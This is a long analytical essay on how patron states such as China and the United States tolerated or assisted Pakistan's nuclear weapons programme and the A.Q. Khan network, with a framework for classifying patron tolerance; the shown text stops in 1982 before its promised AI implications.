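# Patron Tolerance of Client Proliferation: Pakistan, the A.Q. Khan Network, North Korea and the Implications for AI

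## Patrons, clients and what it takes to build a bomb

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states that did not have them. Governments that already have these weapons have mostly opposed it since the 1960s and have set up treaties, export rules and inspections to prevent it. Yet several of the states that got the bomb anyway were their partners. Pakistan built its bomb with Chinese help while receiving American money and arms. A Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea became a nuclear power while China, its neighbor, was its main trading partner.

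The puzzle is harder to explain because the same governments have stopped other partners. American officials worked hard to keep Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, while Israel, South Africa and Pakistan got them. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) disputes the conclusion of many scholars that Washington made exceptions for friends it needed. Drawing on declassified documents and interviews, it argues that American officials tried to stop all three and, once they had failed, brokered deals against testing, publicly declaring or assembling nuclear weapons, or transferring nuclear material to others. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* is more critical of these deals, calling them a "blind eye" that lasted as long as the friendly state did not test.

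These two readings overlap, because a government that bargains over nuclear tests is still trying to limit the damage but has also accepted that its partner will have the bomb. Whether that amounts to letting the partner have it depends on how "letting" is defined. The definition also matters for newer technologies, since a great power could one day find that a partner has illicitly obtained advanced artificial intelligence and would face a similar choice.

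### Material, design and missile

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. In practice that means uranium or plutonium.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic weight) that a bomb requires. Enrichment raises that share. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it by irradiating uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

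A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder at high speed. Heavier molecules move to the wall, lighter ones collect near the centre, and the slightly enriched stream passes to the next machine, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas centrifuge*. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links a great many of them. A country that wants such a plant has to make or buy precision parts in bulk, and bulk orders can be traced. But the same machines also make reactor fuel, so the buyer can claim a civilian purpose. A country that can enrich uranium at all can usually produce enough for a weapon within months, according to CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*

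The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the scarcity of fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. A state with enough highly enriched uranium must still design a device that works, and to threaten a distant enemy it also needs an aircraft or missile and a warhead light enough for it to carry. These tasks require different expertise, and in Pakistan they fell to institutions that were hostile to each other. Khan's laboratory enriched uranium, while the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission developed the weapon. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, states that Khan never took part in developing the weapon, despite his reputation as father of the bomb. In the 1990s the two institutions also competed over missiles. The BBC journalist Gordon Corera, in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for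 Bombs* (2006), described the commission working with China on one missile while Khan worked with North Korea on another.

An outside power can help with one step toward a bomb and obstruct the next. In the 1970s, American officials obstructed Pakistan's plutonium route by pressing France over a plutonium separation plant that a French firm was due to deliver, and the firm never finished it. That left Pakistan with the uranium route, for which it relied on Khan.

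### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan was born in Bhopal in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe to study in 1961. In May 1972, the year he took a doctorate in metallurgical engineering, he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he had no official clearance, but his employers let him go, and he went often. Breivik and Toft find no evidence that Pakistan planted him. His thesis supervisor had recommended him because he had the right skills for the job.

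India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, changed Khan's plans. In September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Bhutto had already begun a secret weapons programme after Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971. Khan was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Late that year the Almelo plant gave him German documents on its most advanced centrifuges to translate, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

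Colleagues and officials noticed much of this. According to a government review in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch register of official papers, Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told Dutch investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Dutch intelligence officers were also watching Khan. American intelligence officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the surveillance could continue, though accounts differ about when this happened. In October 1975, after Khan had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show, the Dutch authorities had FDO move him off enrichment work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December.

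Khan took copied centrifuge plans and contact details for nearly a hundred suppliers. The contacts may have been as valuable as the plans. Corera told the Carnegie Council that Khan's buyers visited those suppliers with the stolen plans, asked the price of a part, and offered 50 percent more.

Dutch officials worked out the scale of the loss fairly soon but were slow to admit it. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a website on Dutch nuclear history, records that a government working group concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed, and that reporters for the Dutch radio programme Argos made this finding public in 2005. According to the same website, the much milder version that parliament received in 1980 said the group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power. Dutch ministries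 released the 1979 text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), only in December 2005. A Dutch court had convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

In Pakistan, Khan first worked under the atomic energy commission and quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him independent control of enrichment, and Khan founded the Engineering Research Laboratory, with a plant at Kahuta. His staff first enriched uranium there in April 1978. They adapted their centrifuge, the P-1, from a German design that Khan had handled. The later and faster P-2 came from another German design. In 1981 the president, General Zia ul-Haq, renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories, or KRL.

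### Two sets of rules

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other state make them. The remaining members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All members undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

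Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it broke no treaty by building a bomb. The same is true of India and Israel, and Marvin Miller and Lawrence Scheinman's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* groups the three as the de facto nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The legal burden fell on suppliers that had joined. A nuclear-weapon state that helps a partner build a bomb violates Article I, but one that only watches violates nothing, because no article obliges members to punish anybody. The treaty is also under political strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, with Iran and the United States at odds over a sentence about Iran.

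The rules for missiles are even looser. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding, with no legal force and no means of verification. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and never to export factories for making them. China is not a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the rules, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), and American governments have sanctioned it over restricted missile items.

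### What counts as tolerance

A patron is a stronger state that gives a weaker one, its client, protection, arms, money or trade that it could withhold. The client keeps its own aims and can defy the patron. Leverage is any benefit the patron can withdraw, or penalty it can impose, that matters to the client. Policing is action by the patron to prevent, stop or punish the client's illicit acquisition. "Illicit" here covers theft, smuggling and evasion of suppliers' export laws as well as breaches of treaty, because a definition limited to treaty breaches would exclude Pakistan's programme.

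A patron tolerates an illicit acquisition if and only if it has good evidence of the acquisition, could hinder or punish it, and chooses not to.

The nearest published parallel comes from the study of terrorism. *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) examines governments that knowingly let terrorist groups raise money, recruit or find sanctuary without aiding them directly. Its cases include Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and the United States, where officials ignored fundraising for the Provisional IRA. It excludes governments that actively support the groups, do not know about their activities, lack the capacity to stop them, or try and fail.

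Byman's idea of passive support needs some adjustment for patrons. The governments Byman describes could send police to an address in their own territory, but a patron is dealing with another sovereign government and usually has to give something up to use its leverage. Byman also includes, as a mild form of passive support, a government that misjudges the threat or deliberately never builds the capacity to counter it. For a patron, honest misjudgement is better treated as ignorance. Deliberate blindness is harder to classify, but an official who has seen enough to justify an inquiry but forbids one arguably has good evidence already.

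Two invented states show the distinctions. Arden lends money to Belmar every year and supplies the spare parts for its air force.

Arden's intelligence service photographs an undeclared enrichment plant in Belmar. Arden's defence minister proposes holding back the spare parts until the plant closes. The president refuses and tolerates the plant, because Arden needs Belmar's ports for a war in a neighbouring country.

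Now suppose a state factory in Arden made the centrifuges and Arden's engineers trained the people who run them. Arden has given assistance, which means the patron itself supplies material, design, equipment or training.

In another version, Belmar hides the plant beneath a cement works, and Arden's analysts conclude from satellite pictures that the site only makes cement. Arden is ignorant of the plant. It may have been careless, but nobody in its government chose to let the plant run.

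Or Arden knows everything, but its loans ended years ago and Belmar now buys its spare parts elsewhere. This is inability, because Arden has nothing left to withhold that Belmar would miss. It is also inability if Arden cuts off every loan and every part and the plant keeps running.

Finally, Arden condemns the plant and votes for United Nations sanctions, but only after its diplomats have removed the oil embargo from the text. It also keeps its own border open to trade with Belmar. This is protection, in which the patron objects to the acquisition but limits the pressure that it and others apply. Protection gets closer to tolerance as the client suffers less for ignoring the objection.

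Governments accused of tolerance often answer, usually truthfully, that they protested in private. A protest proves that the patron knew, but it doesn't show whether the patron had the means to stop its client or used them. Arden's ambassador could deliver the same stern note in the tolerance case, the inability case and the protection case. Dutch officials once asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished centrifuge parts to Pakistan. According to Breivik and Toft, the officials had no export ban to invoke and the companies went ahead. The Netherlands was not Pakistan's patron, but its request is an example of protest without means. American officials did have means, in the form of laws for stopping aid over enrichment imports. They applied these laws in 1979 and waived them from 1981 to 1989.

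What happened to the loans and spare parts after the protest is better evidence, but it still needs careful interpretation. A government may hold off for a time to watch a smuggler and find his partners, as the Americans said they wanted to do with Khan, so it matters whether the government ever acted. Officials may also fail to act because nobody with authority made a decision, which is hard to distinguish from a deliberate choice without the internal papers. And a patron can police one step while tolerating another, as in the bargains over testing that Rabinowitz and Miller describe, so any verdict has to specify whether it concerns making the bomb, testing it, or passing the technology on.

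### Timeline, 1974 to 2006

Most of these dates follow Laufer's chronology. The 1987 meeting place is from Corera's talk, and the 1990 entry from Breivik and Toft.

- **May 1974:** India carries out its first nuclear test. Khan writes to Bhutto in September.
- **December 1975:** Khan leaves the Netherlands with centrifuge plans and a list of suppliers.
- **April 1979:** The United States cuts off aid to Pakistan over the Kahuta plant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December soon reverses that policy.
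- **Early 1980s:** Khan acquires plans of a bomb that China tested in 1966.
- **1987:** Khan's associates make a centrifuge deal with Iranian officials in Dubai.
- **1990:** President George H. W. Bush cannot certify that Pakistan has no nuclear weapon, and suspends military aid.
- **1997:** Khan's network starts sending centrifuges to Libya. Transfers to North Korea probably begin around the same time.
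- **May 1998:** India tests again, and Pakistan answers with its first tests.
- **October 2003 to February 2004:** Western officials stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, Libya gives up its weapons programme, and Khan confesses on television. President Pervez Musharraf pardons him.
- **October 2006:** North Korea carries out its first nuclear test.

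## Helping a client get the bomb: China and Pakistan

China gave Pakistan the design of one of its own tested bombs and, by Khan's account, enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told the Washington Post in 2009 that he knew of no other nuclear-weapon state that had given a non-nuclear country highly enriched uranium for military use.

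China and Pakistan were partners before Pakistan began its bomb programme. When the United States stopped selling arms to India and Pakistan over their 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier. According to a declassified 1968 State Department memo published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute at George Washington University, the Pakistani military had apparently let the Chinese examine its American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon, and China was lending Pakistan money without interest. Chinese leaders did not object in principle to new nuclear powers. They called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons, but they regarded the NPT as an unequal treaty and held that other states had as much right to build a bomb as China had.

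### The exchange

The most detailed account of the nuclear deal comes from Khan. He wrote an eleven-page history of the programme for Pakistani intelligence after his detention in January 2004, and had sent a separate account to his wife some months earlier. He also wrote a five-page summary of the dealings with China. Simon Henderson, a former Financial Times journalist who corresponded with him, gave copies to the Washington Post. *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes* (Smith and Warrick, November 2009) described them, and the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) reprinted the full article.

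Khan traced the terms to a conversation between Mao Zedong and Bhutto in mid-1976, two years after India's test. Later that year he went to Beijing for Mao's funeral with two other Pakistani officials. Over several days he explained to three senior figures in the Chinese weapons programme how European centrifuges could speed up their lagging enrichment effort. Chinese specialists then came regularly to Khan's laboratory, which had a guesthouse for them, and Pakistani teams helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. Khan counted 135 planeloads of machines, valves, gauges and other equipment. China got the technology Khan had taken from the Netherlands years before Iran or Libya did, which made it a customer as well as a patron.

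In return China sent 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Khan's colleagues were having trouble making it themselves, and he said the Chinese supply allowed them to start producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982.

By then General Zia was worried that Israel or India would bomb the nuclear sites before Pakistan had a weapon. He sent Khan and a general to Beijing to ask for a loan of bomb-grade uranium, which Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, approved. The Pakistanis flew a military transport plane to Urumqi, in western China, where Chinese soldiers packed 50 one-kilogram ingots for them. China also supplied drawings of a weapon. According to Khan, Pakistan stored the Chinese uranium until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs from its own. Khan then asked whether China wanted the loan back. The Chinese replied that it was now a gift, "in gratitude" for Pakistani help,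 and the laboratory made it into cores for two more weapons.

Some accounts date this flight to 1981. Khan dated Zia's request to mid-1982, and *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012), a report for the US Congress, also gives 1982. That is the better date, though it depends on Khan's memory alone of events two decades earlier.

The design may have saved Pakistan as much time as the uranium. American intelligence learned of the design in 1983, according to *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), a report by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against proliferation. Government weapons experts built a model about the size of a soccer ball, which officials showed to Pakistani diplomats to support their complaints. The experts had concluded that the bomb would work every time, even with small manufacturing errors. That reliability was especially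 useful to Pakistan because, from the end of 1979, American aid depended on Pakistan not testing a bomb. From mid-1985 its engineers tested the parts one by one, and then the whole design with a dummy core.

### How far to trust Khan

Khan had reasons to shape his account. Pakistan's government had confined him and claimed he had sold nuclear secrets on his own, while he insisted in his papers that prime ministers and generals had been involved throughout. He also boasted that a country "unable even to produce bicycle chains" had mastered enrichment.

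On the uranium, though, Khan's vanity makes him more believable. He wanted credit for producing Pakistan's bomb fuel, so he had little to gain by inventing a Chinese gift of the same material. His claim that the gift stayed in storage until his own centrifuges had produced the fuel deserves more suspicion, because it supports his claim to that credit.

Others had reported the gift long before. The Wisconsin Project wrote in 1991 that American officials confirmed a Chinese transfer of weapon-grade uranium. Fred McGoldrick, who worked on nonproliferation at the State Department under Presidents Reagan and Clinton, told the Post that the United States had learned of both the design and the uranium in the 1980s. Other officials said particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan carried signatures of the Chinese bomb programme. Physical evidence also supports the transfer of the design.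 Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* describes how the weapon papers later found in Libya include handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts.

The political story has much less support. Khan is the main source for the terms of the bargain, Deng's approval and the 135 flights, and Mao, Bhutto, Zia and Deng were all dead when he wrote. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Post article "baseless", and China's foreign ministry declined to discuss Khan's specific claims.

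American files could settle much of this, but most remain closed. When the National Security Archive published its collection in 2004, the U.S. government had not declassified a single intelligence report on the subject. The Archive's announcement, *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries*, called the extent of official Chinese help "conjectural". Five years later, *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, on the Archive's blog Unredacted, treated Khan's papers as confirmation of suspicions that American officials had held since the 1980s.

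### Fifteen years of questions

American officials were slow to suspect that China was helping Pakistan. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met Bhutto in August 1976, soon after Bhutto's meeting with Mao. Unredacted recounts that Bhutto told him about that meeting but avoided anything sensitive, and that Kissinger was worried about plutonium rather than enrichment. In September 1979, three years after the exchange began by Khan's account, Charles Van Doren, a senior official at the US arms control agency, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not think China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme.

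By late 1982 American diplomats were asking China directly about its nuclear help to Pakistan, but Ambassador Arthur Hummel reported from Beijing that the Chinese refused to give an "unequivocal answer". A cable the embassy sent the next day helps explain why the Americans did not press harder. China planned to build nuclear power stations, American companies such as Westinghouse hoped for contracts worth billions of dollars, and the embassy recommended closer nuclear cooperation as the way to gain influence over Chinese exports. In June 1983 State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan to produce fissile material and possibly to design a weapon, but they did not know whether the help was continuing.

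The American and Chinese governments then tried to settle the matter through a toast at a White House dinner in January 1984. Premier Zhao Ziyang declared that China did not engage in proliferation or help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. American officials had wanted the statement so that a nuclear trade agreement could go ahead. Paul Wolfowitz, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, wrote beforehand that it was meant to resolve concern over "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan", so he evidently regarded the assistance as a fact. The embassy reported afterwards that Zhao had said China "will" not help others, but a reader noted in the margin that his words did not cover the future. Chinese officials agreed in private that the statement did cover future conduct, but the Reagan administration never got this in writing.

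Both sides initialled the agreement in April. Soon afterwards, according to the Wisconsin Project, American officials learned that Chinese scientists were still working at Kahuta. Congress let the agreement pass in 1985 but barred reactor sales until a president certified that China was not helping other countries get the bomb. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998.

Chinese officials continued to deny helping Pakistan, sometimes with explanations that weakened their denials. In May 1989 a Chinese diplomat denied that China had helped with Pakistan's bomb, and dismissed a rumour about nuclear submarines by saying his country was "the most backward" in that field. Two years later the American embassy reported that Chinese officials still denied any assistance but called Pakistan's programme "defensive" and a check on Indian ambitions. When French diplomats protested about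 a secret reactor that China was building in Algeria, they were told, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again."

American officials never made their own evidence public. They confronted China over the uranium once, in private, and never sought direct sanctions for it, as Smith and Warrick reported. McGoldrick defended the silence as ordinary diplomacy toward a government whose behaviour one hopes to change. Until the 1990s this approach achieved little beyond the toast and China's entry into the IAEA, both in January 1984.

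### Magnets, missiles and reactors

Chinese supply continued after the toast. West German investigators found that two German firms agreed in 1986 to sell Pakistan about 50 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's yield, but Pakistan cancelled because China had offered a lower price. The Wisconsin Project also mentions 1989 reports that China was preparing to explode a Pakistani bomb at China's test site. Two former American bomb designers later claimed that China had carried out such a test in 1990. Kan cites the claim, but the declassified papers do not confirm it.

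The American response to later transfers is much better documented, because by then Congress had passed laws that required sanctions for many such transfers. The dates below come from Kan.

| Transfer | Date | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Technology for the M-11 missile | By June 1991 | Sanctions on two Chinese firms, 25 June 1991; waiver, 23 March 1992 |
| 34 complete M-11 missiles | November 1992 | No formal finding until 21 November 2000; waiver the same day |
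| M-11 equipment | By August 1993 | Sanctions on the aerospace ministry and related firms, 24 August 1993; waiver, 1 November 1994 |
| 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges | Late 1994 to mid-1995 | One-month halt to export financing, February 1996; decision against sanctions, 10 May 1996 |
| Blueprints and equipment for a missile factory | From about 1995 | Nothing announced before the general waiver of November 2000 |
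| Special furnace and diagnostic equipment | 1996 | No finding that China had broken a promise |
| 12 shipments of parts for Shaheen missiles | Early 2001 | Two-year sanctions on one Chinese firm, 1 September 2001; no waiver |

The M-11 is a short-range missile whose payload and range fall on the threshold set by the Missile Technology Control Regime. American law imposed much heavier penalties for whole missiles than for parts, so the penalty depended on which of the two were in the crates at a Pakistani air base. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's nonproliferation centre, told the Senate in 1998 that China had delivered 34 missiles in November 1992. The intelligence agencies said publicly in September 1999 that Pakistan had them. Five days later the State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided. It decided in November 2000, eight years after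 the delivery, and waived the penalty in return for a new Chinese promise not to help others build such missiles.

In the magnet case, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold Khan's laboratory magnets meant to support the spinning cylinders of centrifuges. Chinese leaders said they had not known of the sale and promised to assist only facilities under international inspection. American officials again settled for a promise and decided against sanctions. Within months the press reported a CIA finding that the same subsidiary had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment.

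Most of these promises had some effect, though less than their wording suggested. China apparently stopped sending complete missiles, but it helped Pakistan build a missile factory and later supplied parts. Kan describes a general shift from hardware to technical help that was harder to classify. This help was also harder to punish, because American penalties depended on the category of the goods.

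China helped Pakistan more openly with nuclear reactors. In the early 1990s it began building a nuclear power station at Chashma and put it under IAEA inspection. American diplomats asked China to insist on full-scope safeguards, which would have required inspectors at all of Pakistan's other nuclear facilities, including those that served the weapons programme. Wu Chengjiang of the Chinese foreign ministry answered in January 1992 that the NPT did not require suppliers to do this. The same month, a German company refused to quote a Chinese buyer a price for cooling equipment when he said it was for Pakistan, but agreed when he asked for the same item for a reactor in China.

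Pakistan built a reactor at Khushab that makes plutonium for weapons and is not inspected. The trade press reported suspicions that China had helped, and in 2000 some former American officials suspected that China had also equipped a nearby plant that makes heavy water, which such reactors use. The Clinton administration denied that China was involved but said it did not know where the plant had come from.

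### India, money and the question of control

The usual explanation for China's help is India. China had fought a border war with India in 1962, and a Pakistani bomb would force Indian generals to plan for two nuclear neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) says China supplied the design, the enrichment help and the uranium because it was concerned about Indian power. Some Chinese officials saw such help as stabilising. At a conference in China in November 1992, a minority argued that if nuclear weapons had prevented war between the United States and the Soviet Union, other rivals should have the same chance.

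Yet China was also supplying India. Between 1982 and 1987 it sold India at least 130 tons of heavy water through Alfred Hempel, a German broker, according to the Wisconsin Project. The first 60 tons allowed India to start a reactor outside international inspection and use the reactor's plutonium in bombs. China was arming Pakistan against India, so it had no strategic reason to make these sales. Bribery is a more likely explanation, since German auditors found a 1985 bribe to Hempel's Chinese partners recorded in his books.

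Money had become a motive across the Chinese state. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), citing an American intelligence estimate, reports that the government told its ministries in late 1979 to start selling surplus goods abroad, and that unsafeguarded nuclear exports followed within two years. French diplomats who asked about one such sale in 1981 got the impression that China had no real policy and that each department was trying to earn foreign currency in its own way.

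This gives some support to the claim that the central authorities did not control every export, and the ring magnets fit that claim fairly well. The whole order was worth about $70,000, or $14 a magnet, and it is hard to imagine China's leaders deliberately risking billions of dollars in trade for that. Still, John Deutch, the director of the CIA, and William Perry, the defence secretary, believed that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. The Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative said there was no solid proof. All three had an interest in protecting trade, and the American decision not to impose sanctions relied on a lack of evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped.

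The claim fails for the largest transfers. Soldiers would not load 50 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium onto a foreign military aircraft because a trading company needed foreign currency, and an army would notice 34 ballistic missiles leaving its country. Even in the much smaller case of the furnace, the CIA reportedly judged that senior officials had probably given approval and that others planned to falsify the paperwork. American intelligence chiefs later took a middle position. George Tenet, Deutch's successor, told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted alone and that the government condoned some of what they did.

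So weak control can explain small commercial sales, and perhaps the heavy water for India, but not the bomb design, the uranium or the missiles. The best available explanation for those is the rivalry with India. According to Khan, China also wanted his centrifuges.

### What helping does to later policing

A patron that has helped build a client's bomb has less freedom to act against that client later. If China had accused Pakistan of running a weapons programme, or Khan of selling its secrets, Pakistan could have responded by revealing the dates of the flights and the names of the Chinese scientists. China's denials limited it further. Its help before 1992 broke no treaty it had joined, but after 1984 an admission would have shown that a premier's public statement was false and endangered the reactor trade with America.

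Some evidence suggests that China knew something about Khan's conduct. A senior Pakistani diplomat told American reporters that in 2002 Chinese officials had said Khan was in China bribing people and they wanted him out. This suggests private irritation and possibly a private warning. When the State Department sanctioned members of Khan's network in 2009, it thanked several governments for helping to close the network, but Kan notes that it did not name China. The omission is consistent with China fearing what an investigation would uncover, but China may also have had little to offer or have helped quietly.

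Assistance also creates leverage, because the supplier can withdraw it, but China made little use of this leverage. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, China condemned the tests at the United Nations and backed a resolution asking states to prevent exports to both countries' weapons programmes, but it did not cut off its own nuclear aid to Pakistan. American officials did not always ask China to do more. In 2004, three months after Khan's confession, John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, conceded to Congress that the administration had not asked China to press Pakistan for tighter export controls.

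China found it easier to restrain its own companies, which it could do without accusing Pakistan of anything. According to the National Security Archive, American officials apparently gave China intelligence in early 1998 that Chinese firms were trying to sell equipment for the nuclear programmes of Iran and Pakistan, and China took steps to stop the deals.

### New rules, and supply since

China joined the NPT in March 1992. After that, helping Pakistan build a bomb would breach Article I, and according to Kan, the magnet sale apparently did. China did not issue detailed regulations on nuclear exports until September 1997. The following month it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that agree on which nuclear goods require inspection. It added controls on dual-use nuclear items, which have both civilian and military uses, in June 1998 and on missile technology in August 2002.

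Each of these steps came shortly before a summit with an American president. Kan concludes that China treated nonproliferation more as part of its relations with the United States than as a commitment to international standards. Even so, the rules gave Chinese officials legal grounds they had previously lacked for refusing exports.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members must require full-scope safeguards, in May 2004. It had signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma three weeks earlier, and the group exempts contracts that predate membership. China then built three more reactors there. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States considers only the first two reactors consistent with China's commitments. China has said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covers the third and fourth. China also applied to join the Missile Technology Control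 Regime in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

As of May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, American officials believed that the Chinese government had ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers but that Chinese companies and individuals had not. The United States sanctioned three Chinese entities for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme in October 2023 and three more in April 2024. In September 2024 it sanctioned a Beijing research institute that had worked with Pakistan to obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors. Dawn's *US imposes sanctions on suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme* reports that the motors were for the Shaheen-3 and Ababeel missiles and potentially for larger ones. In March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to another Chinese company, this time over Pakistan's uninspected nuclear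 activities. A 2025 State Department report listed Pakistan among the countries whose weapons programmes Chinese firms and individuals had worked to supply in 2024.

Both governments reject the charges. The Chinese embassy in Washington said in 2024 that China opposed sanctions with no basis in international law and would protect its companies, according to Samaa TV's *US sanctions Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile program*. Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that the United States had listed firms "without sharing any evidence whatsoever", as quoted in The Media Line's *US Sanctions 4 International Companies for Aiding Pakistan’s Missile Program*.

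If the American account is right, China has moved from assisting proliferation towards tolerating it. American officials say that in 2022 they gave China a number of cases of missile-related exports to various countries and asked it to investigate, and that most remained unresolved. Some exports probably get through because policing thousands of exporters of dual-use machinery is difficult, but China has had export controls for more than twenty years and enforces other laws severely. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who worked on these cases, said in 2017 that "over time it becomes a choice" when a government goes two decades without making the effort.

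## Knowing and not stopping: the United States and Pakistan

In April 1979 the Carter administration stopped aid to Pakistan because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route by which American help reached the Afghan resistance. By 1982 the plant was running, and the Reagan administration had agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion.

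### The cut-off of 1979 and its reversal

American intelligence analysts had expected for four years that Pakistan would make its bomb from plutonium. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), they learned of the centrifuge plant only in 1978, after British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases. In January 1979 Arthur Hummel, the US ambassador, apparently confronted General Zia with satellite photographs of the plant at Kahuta. Analysts now thought that Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, though they considered 1984 more likely.

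The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology outside full international inspection, and President Carter had little choice but to apply it in April. His officials did not expect the sanctions to work. In June the State Department admitted in a cable that the effort had "reached a dead end" and that it no longer thought it could reverse the enrichment programme. It was already considering lifting the new sanctions in return for Pakistani restraint. By September officials were discussing a more modest bargain, in which Pakistan would promise not to test a bomb or pass the technology on. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on proliferation, asked European governments that autumn to take a tougher line and found "little enthusiasm".

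American officials had begun to lower their aims some months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the invasion removed most of the remaining pressure on Pakistan. On 8 January 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Deng called this "a very good approach", as Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* (2018) reports. By Khan's account, China, Pakistan's main nuclear supplier, had by then been helping the programme for more than three years.

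Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In March 1981 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that "Pakistan will not give up this program". The Reagan administration then offered $3.2 billion over six years and got Congress to waive the Symington amendment for five years, though Congress insisted that aid stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The main American objective had become preventing a test.

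### Walters and the red lines

In the spring of 1982 American diplomats and intelligence officers discovered that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres of a kind used in nuclear explosives. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia in secret. Walters and Zia first met on 4 and 5 July 1982, according to the cables in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

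Walters told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistani agents had sent designs for bomb components to buyers in several countries to have the components made there. He also said that the law required the administration to inform Congress. Zia denied everything. The next day he told Walters, "Your information must be right", but his written reply to Reagan called the same information a "total fabrication". Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts "or is the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". He thought Zia was saving face and had understood the message.

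The purchases continued, so Walters went back in October. This time he showed Zia drawings of a bomb design with Chinese features and warned that American aid was in "grave jeopardy". Zia gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a weapon. He also asked for an advanced radar warning receiver for the F-16 fighters he was buying.

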